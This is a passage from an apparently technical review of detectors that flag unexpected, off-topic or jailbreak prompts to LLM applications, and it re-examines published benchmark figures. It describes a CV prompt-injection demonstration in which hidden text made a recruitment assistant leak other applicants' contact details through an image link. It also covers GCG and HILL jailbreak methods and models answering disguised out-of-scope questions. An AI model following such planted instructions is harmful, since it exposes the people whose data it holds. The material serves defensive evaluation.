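| OffensEval | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.803 | 0.726 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Davidson | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.772 | 0.629 | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Civil Comments | 0.925 | 0.968 | 0.800 | 0.623 | 20.8% | 17.2% |
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.425 | 0.272 | 15.8% | 17.3% |
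| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 0.560 | 0.415 | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 0.672 | 0.536 | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 0.759 | 0.379 | 0.224 | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 0.450 | 0.229 | 81.4% | 87.6% |

T3 beats both distances on every row. Much of the gain seems to come from the features, because a Gaussian mixture fitted directly to the Qwen embeddings reached an AUROC of only 0.728 on OffensEval and 0.274 on AdvBench. But that baseline used one embedding model instead of three, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the features.

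The Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on four of the five sets of harmful requests. An AUROC of 0.229 means that in 77% of pairs of one safe and one harmful prompt, the safe prompt was further from the reference mean. This is probably because the safe set covers many kinds of instruction and conversation, whereas a harmful request is often a short, plain sentence that lies near the middle of that set.

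The baseline may also be unusually weak here. In a separate illustration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Ganguly and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.944 from Mahalanobis distance, far above that method's best result in the table.

### False alarms or misses?

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as a false-alarm rate, but their published numbers don't fit that definition.

One test used OR-Bench, a benchmark of safe prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. The test had 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, and the mixture version of T3 had an FPR95 of 22.17%. That is 133 of the 600 harmful prompts, but it would be 332.55 of the 1,500 safe ones, which is not a whole number. In another test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, the FPR95 was 4.35%, which is 2 of the 46 attacks but not a whole number of safe prompts.

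The F1 scores on OR-Bench support the same conclusion. Five of the baselines have an F1 of exactly 0.8333, which is what a detector would get by labeling all 2,100 prompts safe, if *safe* is the positive class.

The figures are therefore almost certainly miss rates at the threshold that lets 95% of safe prompts pass. Under this reading, T3 misses 2 in 100 offensive posts on OffensEval and flags 5 in 100 safe prompts. The difference matters when nearly all of an application's prompts are safe, because users would see two and a half times as many false alarms as the paper's definition suggests. On XSTest, T3 would miss more than 80% of the harmful prompts at the same threshold.

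The size of T3's lead also depends on the baseline. The paper reports a 37-fold reduction in FPR95 on OffensEval "over the best baseline", which compares T3's 2.0% with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a specialised safety model. But the same table lists lower rates for Perspective API, a commercial toxicity-scoring service (51.7%), and PolyGuard, another safety model (53.2%). Compared with Perspective API, T3's reduction is still very large, at about 26-fold.

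The correction makes a bigger difference on Davidson. The paper compares T3's 3.5% with DuoGuard's 61.7%, but Perspective API had 10.7%, so the real gain is about threefold. On Civil Comments, Perspective API did better than T3, with an AUROC of 0.971 and an FPR95 of 14.1%.

For the OR-Bench test, Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on 3,500 safe prompts from OR-Bench, so the result doesn't apply to the general filter. They present it as evidence that T3 rarely refuses harmless prompts with alarming wording. Even with this training, though, T3's lowest FPR95 was 22.2%, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta.

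### Harm or genre?

The safe prompts in most of these tests are instructions and conversations with an assistant, whereas OffensEval and Davidson consist of social-media posts. A detector could separate the two by genre without responding to offensiveness. T3 might flag a harmless post about the weather as readily as an insult, and checking this would require harmless social-media posts in the test.

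The results fit this explanation fairly well. T3 is nearly perfect on two collections of posts and much weaker on most collections of requests, where the harmful text has the same form as the safe text. AdvBench is an exception, with an AUROC of about 0.96, so genre probably isn't the whole explanation.

The tests of transfer to new domains have a similar weakness, because their safe prompts still came from the general mix. T3 reached an AUROC above 0.995 on harmful prompts about programming and human resources, and Ganguly and colleagues conclude that it needs no retraining for such domains. But a company with a human-resources assistant would also need to know how often T3 flags ordinary questions, such as those about parental leave.

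The same question arises with HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful commands as a curious student's questions. With 1,250 ordinary instructions as the reference set, T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 and apparently missed only 2 of 46 attacks. A natural test would compare the attacks with real students' questions about chemistry, because the phrase "I am studying chemistry" may be unusual among general instructions even when a harmless question follows it.

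T3 did less well on WildGuardMix, a set of prompts for chat models, but the result is probably more realistic. On the human-labelled part, T3's AUROC was 0.862 with the mixture and 0.888 with the SVM. The harmful class also includes harmless prompts written in the style of an attack, which a typicality detector has good reason to flag but a harm detector doesn't.

T3 fails when the reference set contains the kind of text it should reject. Ganguly and colleagues tried to separate the preferred responses in Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset from the rejected ones, and every method they tested had an AUROC of about 0.5. The preferred responses include lists of profanities, and the embeddings of the two groups had cosine similarities above 0.95. The paper's appendix still lists hh-rlhf among the four sources of the 40,000 safe examples, but the main text names only the other three.

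None of this tests whether a detector can recognise a harmless request outside the assistant's purpose, which is what the kitchenware shop needs. The closest experiment used mathematics problems as expected text and topics such as philosophy and cooking as unexpected text. Nearly all the methods, including simple ones, did extremely well, so the results give the shop no reason to prefer T3. Ganguly and colleagues report no near-OOD test like CLINC150.

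### A score that depends on the rest of the batch

Recall and coverage use a ball whose size depends on the other prompts in the test batch. The same prompt can therefore get different scores on different occasions. Ganguly and colleagues tested the features separately on four benchmarks:

| Features | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and density | 0.949 to 0.967 | 21% to 35% |
| Recall and coverage | 0.985 to 0.999 | 0.1% to 3.9% |
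| All four | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.1% to 1.6% |

The two features that depend on the batch account for most of T3's accuracy at the strict threshold. They may be of little use for detecting an unusual prompt that arrives alone.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 reference prompts and scores a batch of 100 new ones with *k* = 5. The batch contains one request for a hamster's name and 99 ordinary questions. The hamster request is far from everything, so its ball must be large to reach its fifth-nearest neighbor among the other 99. The reference prompts come from the same distribution as those 99 and are about ten times as numerous, so the ball contains about 50 of them. An ordinary question's ball is much smaller but also contains about 50 reference prompts. For both, recall is about 5% and coverage will nearly always be 1.

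The example reflects a general result. Ganguly and colleagues prove that recall averages *k*/*n* for a batch of *n* expected prompts, because reference prompts and test prompts are then interchangeable. The same argument applies to a single outlier in an otherwise ordinary batch, however strange the outlier is.

Now suppose the batch contains 20 hamster requests. The fifth nearest neighbour of each one is probably another hamster request, so the ball around each request is tiny and contains no reference prompts. Both features fall to zero, so the requests are easy to detect.

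The paper's tests resemble the second case, since they used up to 10,000 harmful texts from each benchmark. In slides about T3, Ganguly and colleagues also describe testing on a mixture of expected and unexpected data. For an application that receives unusual prompts one at a time, the results for precision and density alone better indicate performance. With only those two measures, the AUROC is about 0.95 or more, still well above the simple baselines, though the doubts about genre apply here too.

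The choice of embedding models also matters more than the paper's conclusions suggest. When Ganguly and colleagues switched to embedding models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, T3's FPR95 on OffensEval rose from about 2% to between 28% and 41%. T3 still outperformed the other methods, as they emphasise, but a builder who made the same switch would get a much worse filter.

T3 doesn't need 40,000 examples to be useful. Its AUROC reached roughly 0.90 with 1,000 safe prompts, which many applications could collect.

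### Counting transitions between layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector for every token. It therefore computes many vectors for a prompt, whereas an embedding is only one. Shaheen and Mendelson built a detector that checks whether a prompt's vectors change from layer to layer as those of expected prompts do.

The vectors inside a model are hard to use directly because many concepts share the same directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites such a vector as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. Its training typically minimises

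‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *h* is the model's vector, *z* is the list of features, and *ĥ* is the vector reconstructed from that list. The first term preserves information, and the second pushes most features to zero. Many of the remaining features correspond to something a person can name, such as financial transactions.

Shaheen and Mendelson use existing autoencoders with about 16,000 features for each layer of Gemma-2. At each layer, they average each feature over the prompt's tokens, discard features that are common in all kinds of text, and keep the ten strongest. This turns a prompt into a sequence of sets of ten features, one set per layer.

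The detector then counts, over the reference set, how often feature *i* at one layer occurs together with feature *j* at the next. The counts give an estimated transition probability:

*p*_ℓ(*j* | *i*) = (*C*_ℓ(*i*, *j*) + α) / (*N*_ℓ(*i*) + α*D*)

*C*_ℓ(*i*, *j*) is the number of reference prompts with that pair, *N*_ℓ(*i*) is the total for all pairs that start with *i*, and *D* is the number of features. The small constant α keeps unseen pairs from having probability zero. Ten features at one layer and ten at the next make 100 pairs, and the prompt's score is the average of −log *p* over these pairs and all the layers. In this Markov model, each step depends only on the one before it.

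Suppose a feature for deliveries is active at layer 16 in 400 of the shop's reference prompts. Each of those prompts has ten active features at layer 17, so *N* is 4,000. If a feature for calendar dates is active at layer 17 in 300 of those prompts, then with α = 0.01 and *D* = 16,000, the transition from deliveries to dates has a probability of 0.072 and adds 2.6 nats to the sum before averaging. A transition from deliveries to a feature that never followed it adds 12.9 nats.

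If the first feature in a transition never occurred in the reference set, the formula assigns the transition a probability of 1/*D*, which adds only 9.7 nats. An unfamiliar combination of familiar features can therefore score as stranger than a completely unfamiliar feature.

These are the results for the two sizes of Gemma-2. Shaheen and Mendelson treat unexpected text as the positive class, so FPR95 should be the share of expected texts wrongly flagged at the threshold that flags 95% of unexpected ones.

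| Expected → unexpected text | AUROC, 2B | AUROC, 9B | FPR95, 2B | FPR95, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, science and technology → rest | 0.90 | 0.87 | 50% | 45% |
| AG News, business → rest | 0.98 | 0.90 | 3% | 31% |
| AG News, sport → rest | 0.92 | 0.83 | 41% | 54% |
| AG News, world → rest | 0.88 | 0.81 | 51% | 59% |
| SNIPS | 0.970 | 0.900 | 15% | 32% |
| ROSTD | 0.953 | 0.945 | 18% | 21% |
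| CLINC150 | 0.739 | 0.836 | 83% | 48% |
| 20 Newsgroups → IMDB | 0.917 | 0.954 | 62% | 34% |

The detector clearly beat the likelihood ratio on AG News, but even there, false-alarm rates were 41% or more on three of the four splits at the strict threshold. The larger model did worse in six of the eight rows, so a bigger model won't necessarily give a better detector.

The 2B model's far-OOD result is disappointing. It had an AUROC of 0.917 at telling newsgroup posts from film reviews, while a frozen RoBERTa with a simple distance measure separates the two datasets almost perfectly. An application that mainly needs to catch text from another domain doesn't need the more complex detector.

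The approach failed most clearly on CLINC150. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to the autoencoder's features being coarser than the dataset's 150 very specific intents. Different intents then activate much the same features and follow similar paths through the layers, so the transitions of an unsupported request look like those of a supported one. They regard this as a fundamental limitation of the approach and suggest that the larger model's greater capacity partly relieves it.

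The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Both models used autoencoders with 16,000 features, so the improvement from 2B to 9B can't come from having more features. Another possible cause is the breadth of the reference set. The table of counts covers 150 intents, so most transitions in short commands have probably occurred in some expected request, and few pairs look surprising. An autoencoder with 65,000 features, which the paper proposes for future work, would help distinguish the two explanations.

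Better evidence that transitions matter comes from a simplified detector that only checked which features and combinations had occurred in the expected text. Its average AUROC was 0.845 for single features and 0.916 for pairs in adjacent layers, with no further gain from sequences of three. More complex sequence models did no better than the Markov model, which averaged 0.919 on AG News, compared with 0.910 for a recurrent neural network.

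The autoencoder also seems necessary, because the average AUROC fell to 0.753 when Shaheen and Mendelson used the strongest raw activations instead of its features. But they do not report a comparison with Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance on Gemma's own vectors, so it is unclear how accurate a simpler score would have been.

A builder can look up what the features represent, which is an advantage of this method. For a story about quarterly losses at Gateway, a computer maker, the listed transitions lead from business acquisitions to financial metrics, which helps explain why the detector mistook a technology story for business news. Other explanations are less helpful. For a story about a Microsoft messaging server, two of the transitions lead to a feature labelled as electron interactions and superconductivity.

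The selection of pairs may be part of the problem. To explain why the prompt's overall score was low, the paper lists the pairs with the *highest* −log *p*, which are the least expected ones in the prompt. Pairs with low values would be more informative.

### Ranks of neighbours across layers

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, also follow a prompt through the layers, but their detector, MTK, needs no autoencoder. It is meant to catch jailbreaks without flagging harmless prompts that look alarming, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?". MTK is based on the idea that a jailbreak contains a harmful request inside wording that makes the model comply, so it should resemble harmful prompts at some layers and harmless ones at others.

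MTK stores the vector of the last token at every layer for 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts. For a new prompt, it sorts all 1,600 by distance at each layer and averages the positions of the ten nearest *benign* prompts in the sorted list. If the ten nearest prompts are all benign, their positions are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If 30 harmful prompts come first and the next ten are benign, the positions are 31 to 40 and the average is 35.5.

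The averages for all the layers form the prompt's trajectory. An ordinary question might have averages of 5.5, 6 and 5.5 at three successive layers, while a jailbreak might have 12, 35.5 and 8. Ranks depend only on the order of the distances, so differences in vector scale between layers don't affect them.

The builder then fits an *isolation forest* to the benign trajectories. The forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen coordinates, and points that take few splits to separate from the rest count as unusual. The builder sets the threshold so that the detector flags, for example, 5% of benign trajectories. Replacing the forest with a one-class SVM gave similar results.

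Across ten kinds of jailbreak and four language models, the mean AUROC was 0.940, and MTK had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations. A narrower test used attacks made with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the method that appends gibberish suffixes. It also measured false alarms on ordinary prompts and on alarming-looking harmless prompts from OR-Bench:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Alarming-looking harmless prompts flagged |
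|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| SmoothLLM, which varies the prompt and compares the outputs | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal inside the model | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| SelfDefend, which asks a second language model | 99% | 4% | 55% |

MTK has the best balance in this table, though SmoothLLM is close. Surprisingly, MTK flags alarming-looking prompts less often than ordinary ones. This may be partly because 200 of the 800 benign prompts in its bank also look alarming and come from OR-Bench, the source of the test prompts.

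Zhang and colleagues also added alarming-looking harmless prompts to the other detectors' training data, to check whether such examples explain MTK's advantage. This halved SelfDefend's false-alarm rate on these prompts to 26%. SmoothLLM's rate fell to 2%, but it then caught only 81% of the attacks. The added examples therefore don't fully explain MTK's advantage, but its 2% false-alarm rate is still for a kind of prompt it was trained on.

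A second overlap comes from AdvBench, which Zhang and colleagues say they used for some of the harmful prompts in the bank and for the requests from which they built the jailbreaks. This conflicts with their statement that the bank and the test data come from different datasets, which would rule out leakage. An attack would be easier to recognise if the bank already contained the request it was built around, or one much like it.

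A shop can apply the lesson from the OR-Bench prompts without adopting MTK. Its customers may well ask which cleaver will get through a leg bone, and a detector is less likely to flag that question if the reference set contains similar ones.

MTK is a one-class detector only in its last step. If the bank contained only benign prompts, the ten nearest benign prompts would rank 1 to 10 at every layer for every input, so the ranks would carry no signal. The harmful half of the bank makes the ranks informative and also determines what MTK can detect. A request for a hamster's name would pass because it is much closer to general benign instructions than to harmful requests. The shop might be able to detect off-topic prompts by putting its own past questions in one half of the bank and general requests in the other, but the experiments cover only jailbreaks.

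## Training a classifier with examples of unexpected prompts

MTK already relies on examples of prompts to reject, called negatives. Outlier exposure uses negatives more directly by training an ordinary classifier to tell them apart from the reference set. The classifier's probability that a prompt is unexpected is the OOD score.

Almost any text classifier will work. The hard part is choosing the examples of unexpected text, since the method relies on the hope that a detector trained on some kinds will also catch others.

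### What the classifier learns

If the training set has equal numbers of expected prompts and negatives, the best possible classifier outputs

*P*(unexpected | *x*) = *p*_neg(*x*) / [*p*_neg(*x*) + *p*_in(*x*)]

where *p*_neg is the distribution of the negatives. This probability rises whenever *p*_neg/*p*_in does, so it ranks prompts exactly as a likelihood ratio would with the negatives as the OOD proxy. According to *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), such a classifier is already optimal if the unexpected inputs it meets in use come from the same distribution as its negatives. For any other unexpected input, the result depends on which negatives the builder chose.

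Suppose the kitchenware shop uses mathematics problems as negatives. Each prompt's embedding has two numbers. The embeddings of the shop's expected prompts are centred on (0, 0), those of the mathematics problems are centred on (4, 0), and both groups have a variance of 1 in each direction. The best classifier's output is then 1 / (1 + exp(8 − 4*x*₁)), where *x*₁ is the first coordinate of the prompt's embedding.

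| Prompt | Position | Squared distance from the reference mean | Probability of "unexpected" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical question about an order | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.03% |
| Typical mathematics problem | (4, 0) | 16 | 99.97% |
| Request for a hamster's name | (0, 6) | 36 | 0.03% |
| Question about a tenancy agreement | (−4, 0) | 16 | About 4 in 100 billion |

The hamster request is further from the expected prompts than anything else in the table, but the classifier gives it the same score as a typical order question. It scores the tenancy question as even more expected, because that question lies on the opposite side from the mathematics problems. More data of the same two kinds wouldn't help, since the classifier's boundary is already the best one between them. A neural network might draw a less regular boundary, but its training wouldn't determine which side the hamster request should fall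 on.

Mahalanobis distance would flag all three unexpected prompts here. The classifier works better when unexpected prompts lie close to the expected ones and the builder has examples of them. If the shop often receives questions about garden furniture, a classifier can learn from a few hundred of them which small differences matter, whereas Mahalanobis distance weights each difference by how much the reference set varies in that direction. The spam tests were a case of this kind, and even a support vector machine trained on both classes was nearly perfect on them.

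### Which negatives help

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly applied outlier exposure to classifiers that already had several classes. They kept those classes and fine-tuned the classifier to minimise

−log *f*_y(*x*) + λ *H*(*U*; *f*(*x*′))

where *x* is an expected text with correct class *y*, *x*′ is a negative, and *f* gives the class probabilities. The second term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution *U* and the classifier's output, and it is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With 20 newsgroups, the ideal output for a negative is 5% for each group. The OOD score is the highest class probability with its sign reversed. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried classifiers with a separate "reject" class, which were less competitive.

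For text, they used small recurrent networks and took sentences from Wikipedia as negatives. The unexpected test texts came from other sources. These are averages over ten runs:

| Expected text | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | Expected texts flagged when it catches 90% of unexpected ones, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.827 | 0.977 | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC, short questions | 0.821 | 0.993 | 43.5% | 0.8% |
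| SST, film reviews | 0.616 | 0.893 | 74.9% | 27.3% |

So negative examples can improve detection of text they don't resemble, at least when the original detector is weak. They also don't have to come from one particular source. With books from Project Gutenberg in place of Wikipedia, the AUROC for film reviews was 0.901.

When Hendrycks and colleagues made negatives by adding noise to expected images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. The variety of the negatives mattered more than their number. When they increased the number of classes among the negatives from 10 to 30 in another image experiment, the area under the precision–recall curve (a measure that takes account of how rare unexpected inputs are) rose from 78.5% to 85.1%. Going from 30 to 50 classes added only 0.2 points.

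Negatives can also be too easy to recognise. If the shop's customers write in lower case and the negatives are edited encyclopedia sentences, a classifier can separate the training data using capital letters. In their text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues significantly improved detection by preprocessing the negatives to look more like the expected text. Hard negatives alone aren't enough, though, because giving them extra weight improved detection of the hardest unexpected images but slightly worsened detection of plain noise.

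CLINC150 is a tougher test of Wikipedia negatives because its out-of-scope queries are written in the same style as the supported ones. Larson and colleagues trained some two-class classifiers on 1,000 supported requests and 250 out-of-scope queries. They trained others on all 15,000 supported requests, with 14,750 Wikipedia sentences added to the 250 out-of-scope queries. With the larger training set, BERT caught 40.4% of out-of-scope queries, down from 46.5%, and a small network on top of sentence embeddings caught 32.4%, down from 52.8%. Three weaker classifiers improved. The number of supported requests also changed, so the Wikipedia sentences may not explain the whole drop, but they were clearly no substitute for real out-of-scope queries.

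When Larson and colleagues gave BERT an extra out-of-scope class, increasing the training examples of that class from 100 to 250 raised the share of out-of-scope queries it caught from 40.3% to 59.2%. However, a threshold on BERT's confidence caught 52.3% with no out-of-scope queries in its training. Training on 100 carefully written out-of-scope queries was therefore less effective than training on none, although the experimenters used out-of-scope queries to choose the threshold. The comparison is also incomplete because the paper doesn't give false-alarm rates for these detectors.

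### Negatives written by a language model

Writing negatives by hand takes a lot of work, so a builder may have a language model write them instead. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues did this with Llama 3 70B in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025). For near-OOD negatives, they put expected texts in the prompt as examples. For far-OOD negatives, they first had the model write a few seed examples from a different domain, then used those to prompt for more. They filtered out invalid texts, repetitive texts and texts of unsuitable length.

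They used these negatives to train Llama-2 13B to classify text as acceptable, unacceptable or out of distribution. The expected data were online comments from Civil Comments, or prompts and responses about unethical behaviour from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. The table gives the share of unexpected texts the classifier misses when it lets 95% of expected ones through.

| Expected → unexpected text | Best score without negatives | Synthetic negatives | Real negatives |
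|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments → school mathematics | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Civil Comments → SST-2 film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Civil Comments → ToxiGen, toxic statements | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| BeaverTails → school mathematics | 24.5% | 0% | 0.2% |
| BeaverTails → two other categories | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| BeaverTails → another two categories | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Synthetic negatives worked as well as real ones on mathematics but much worse on the harder pairs. The detectors trained without negatives did far worse, but all of them relied on a two-class classifier's outputs and activations. Abbas and colleagues didn't test distances between embeddings, which in other experiments separated text from different domains almost perfectly without any negatives.

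The negatives were also generated to match the test, so a detector tested on mathematics problems was trained with synthetic mathematics problems. A shop can prepare in this way for the unexpected prompts it has thought of, but not for others, such as a question about hamsters. A further experiment tested a detector on a kind of prompt that was missing from its negatives. Trained with synthetic toxic statements and mathematics problems, the detector caught every programming problem at the same threshold. That is encouraging, but mathematics and programming problems are both very unlike online comments, so training with one may prepare a detector for the other better than for a prompt about a pet's name.

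Combining detection with the original task lowered accuracy at that task from 83.5% to 68.9% on the BeaverTails pair in the fifth row. A separate two-class detector leaves the original classifier unchanged. With Civil Comments and film reviews, it missed 8.1% of unexpected texts, compared with 10.2% for the three-class model. The choice of generator had a smaller effect. When the negatives came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the three-class model missed 13.6% on the same pair.

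### Judging relevance to a system prompt

Each of these classifiers works for only one application, and an application that hasn't launched yet has no user prompts to train on. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Yee and Khoo avoid both problems with classifiers that receive both the user's prompt and the system prompt (the developer's instructions, which describe what the application is for) and judge whether the first is relevant to the second.

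The method begins with a written description of what kinds of application exist, what their users ask, and what counts as off topic. A language model uses this description to generate many different system prompts, each with user prompts labelled on topic or off topic, so real users don't have to write any. For example, a system prompt might describe a kitchenware shop's assistant, with a question about a late saucepan delivery labelled on topic and a request for help with a physics essay labelled off topic.

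Which prompts count as negative examples now depends on the application. A physics question is off topic for the shop but on topic for a tutor. If the training data pair physics questions with both system prompts, a classifier can't succeed by learning to flag physics, and has to compare each question with its system prompt. A new application then needs only a system prompt, not a reference set.

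Chua and colleagues fine-tuned two kinds of classifier on the generated pairs. The *bi-encoder*, built on a small Jina embedding model, encodes the system prompt and the user prompt separately and then compares them. The *cross-encoder*, built on a RoBERTa model for sentence similarity, encodes both prompts together, so it can relate a word in the user prompt to a particular clause in the system prompt. The cross-encoder is typically more accurate on short texts, but the bi-encoder accepts longer system prompts and costs slightly less to run.

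The main test used 17,201 synthetic examples, with cosine similarity and prompted language models among the baselines, and Chua and colleagues report that the trained classifiers outperform heuristic approaches. They also tested on examples that several other language models had written:

| Test examples written by | Number | Classifier | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 326 | Cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
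| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 326 | Bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29,635 | Cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29,635 | Bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are off topic, and recall is the share of off-topic prompts that the classifier flags. The paper also reports an F1 of 0.99 for the bi-encoder on the Llama examples, but a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90 give an F1 of 0.93.

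### What a synthetic test can show

A high score on examples from the training generator shows that the classifier has learned to recognize the kind of off-topic prompt that generator produces, but customers' prompts may be different. A language model asked for a prompt that is off topic for a kitchenware shop may well produce something obvious, like the physics essay. A question about a garden bench is closer to what the shop will receive, and harder to label.

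The generator may also leave unintended clues. If its on-topic prompts tend to repeat words from the system prompt, such as "order", "return" and "delivery", a classifier could do well by looking for shared words. It would then flag a customer who writes "still nothing, its been 9 days", even though late delivery is one of the most common complaints a shop gets.

Testing on another model's examples controls for the quirks of a single generator, but not for habits that language models share, such as writing complete, correctly spelled questions. The drop in recall on the Llama examples suggests that it makes some difference which model generated the test examples. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may not fully represent real behaviour, and that they worked mainly in English. They also see a conceptual problem with very open-ended system prompts, since little is off topic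 for an assistant that should "help the user with anything".

Singapore's Government Technology Agency, where the researchers work, has used the off-topic classifiers internally since September 2024. This suggests that the method is practical, but it doesn't measure its accuracy. For the shop, a few hundred labeled real prompts would be a more informative test than another 30,000 synthetic ones.

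Chua and colleagues also report that the classifiers generalise to jailbreaks and harmful prompts. This makes sense for an application with a narrow purpose, because a request for bomb-making instructions is irrelevant to kitchenware. The kettle prompt would still pass, because it is relevant to the shop. A test set of only attacks measures misses but not false alarms, so a classifier that flagged everything would score perfectly.

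### A classifier for job applications

In *Domain-specific prompt injection detection*, Hull and Capitella of the security company WithSecure built a classifier for a single application, a sample recruitment assistant that used GPT-4 Turbo to pick the best candidate from a set of CVs. An attacker could hide instructions in a CV, which is a form of prompt injection. In their demonstration, the hidden text made the assistant insert an image link containing the other applicants' names and contact details, and the recruiter's browser sent those details to the attacker when it loaded the image.

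One study fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on legitimate CVs, standalone injection attempts, and CVs containing injections. Precision was 97% and recall 80% after the first epoch, compared with 86% and 78% after the tenth. All the published figures are consistent with a test set of 40 legitimate texts and 40 injections. If that was the test set, the classifier caught 32 injections with one false alarm after the first epoch, and 31 with five false alarms after the tenth. Each injection would account for 2.5 percentage points of recall, so most of the variation between epochs would come from a handful of texts.

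The application flags a CV when the probability of an injection is at least 0.95. In manual tests, the classifier recognised requests for an administrator's password, both alone and inside a CV, but it also flagged "This is a test". Hull and Capitella count this as a false alarm, which is correct for an injection detector, but a detector of unexpected input should flag the sentence because it isn't a CV. The classifier probably flagged it because most short, free-standing sentences in the training data were injections.

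The classifier also caught injections in French, German, Japanese and other languages. Hull and Capitella believed their training data were in English, so they attributed this to similarities BERT had learned between languages. However, deepset, the company that published the injection examples, says it included translations, so the classifier may simply have trained on injections in some of those languages.

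Builders of such classifiers tend to add training examples as they find weaknesses, as the same dataset illustrates. deepset's early models let an injection through if a legitimate prompt accompanied it, especially if that prompt came from the training data, so the company added randomly combined prompts as training examples. A weakness can become a new set of negatives only after someone discovers it.

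### Asking a general model for a verdict

A builder can also skip the training, describe the application's scope to a general language model, and ask it whether each prompt falls within that scope. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* is a ready-made check of this kind, for which the builder supplies the name of a model, a description of the scope and a confidence threshold. The documentation gives an example that would almost suit the kitchenware shop. Its scope is customer support for an online store, covering order status, returns, shipping and product questions, and its threshold is 0.7.

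This approach doesn't depend on a sample of negatives. A capable model can use its general knowledge to classify a request to name a hamster as outside customer support, even if nobody mentioned pets. The description can also draw distinctions that a reference set can't, such as that the shop answers questions about seasoning pans but not about recipes. However, the builder depends on the model's interpretation of the description and pays for a language model call with every prompt.

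The confidence value may not be usable directly as an OOD score, because its meaning is unclear. In the documentation's sample output, the check doesn't flag a prompt with a confidence of 0.85, although the threshold is 0.7. If the value were the probability that the prompt is off topic, the check should have flagged it. The value may instead be the model's confidence in its verdict, whether that verdict is on topic or off topic. The written definition doesn't resolve this, since it refers to prompt injection, apparently by mistake.

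OpenAI's documentation gives no accuracy figures for the off-topic check. A related OpenAI check, *prompt injection detection*, has a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic conversations with tool calls, half of which contain an action that doesn't match the user's request. Those results don't show how accurate the off-topic check is. Builders with labelled prompts can measure that check directly with OpenAI's evaluation tool, which computes AUROC, precision at chosen levels of recall, and response time.

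The nearest published evidence concerns a simpler arrangement, in which the assistant itself has to refuse whatever its system prompt excludes. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each had 50 questions within its scope, which ChatGPT-5 wrote and three people checked. The out-of-scope questions were 3,351 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge. In a disguised version, another language model rewrote each question to look as if it belonged to the assistant's domain, while keeping what it asked. These are some of the English results:

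| Model | In-scope questions refused | Plain out-of-scope questions answered | Disguised ones answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 1.0% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 26.9% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

The best models of 2025 were already good at staying within their scope, but the others varied so widely that a builder can't assume a given model will do so. The plain questions are also easy cases, because an exam question with lettered options looks nothing like a message to a bank. None of the tests covers an ordinary request that falls just outside the scope, like the one about the garden bench.

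Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Lei and colleagues added a sentence after the user's message that told the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. Llama-3.3 then answered only 14.6% of the disguised questions and still accepted 98.3% of those within scope. With the same sentence, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 43.4% of the in-scope questions, up from 3.3%. Builders who change the wording of a prompted check therefore have to measure both kinds of error again on the model they use.

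These results may underestimate how well a separate check would work, since it only has to classify the prompt, not answer it. A separate check can also judge each prompt without the earlier conversation. That would have helped in another of Lei and colleagues' experiments, where Llama-3.3, acting as a human resources assistant, refused 99.6% of plain out-of-scope questions, but only 53.0% when it had just answered one disguised question. But some prompts make no sense without the conversation. If a customer asks about a frying pan and then writes "and the blue one?", a check that reads only the last message can't tell whether it is about kitchenware.

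## Where the detectors break

### The same request with a different surface

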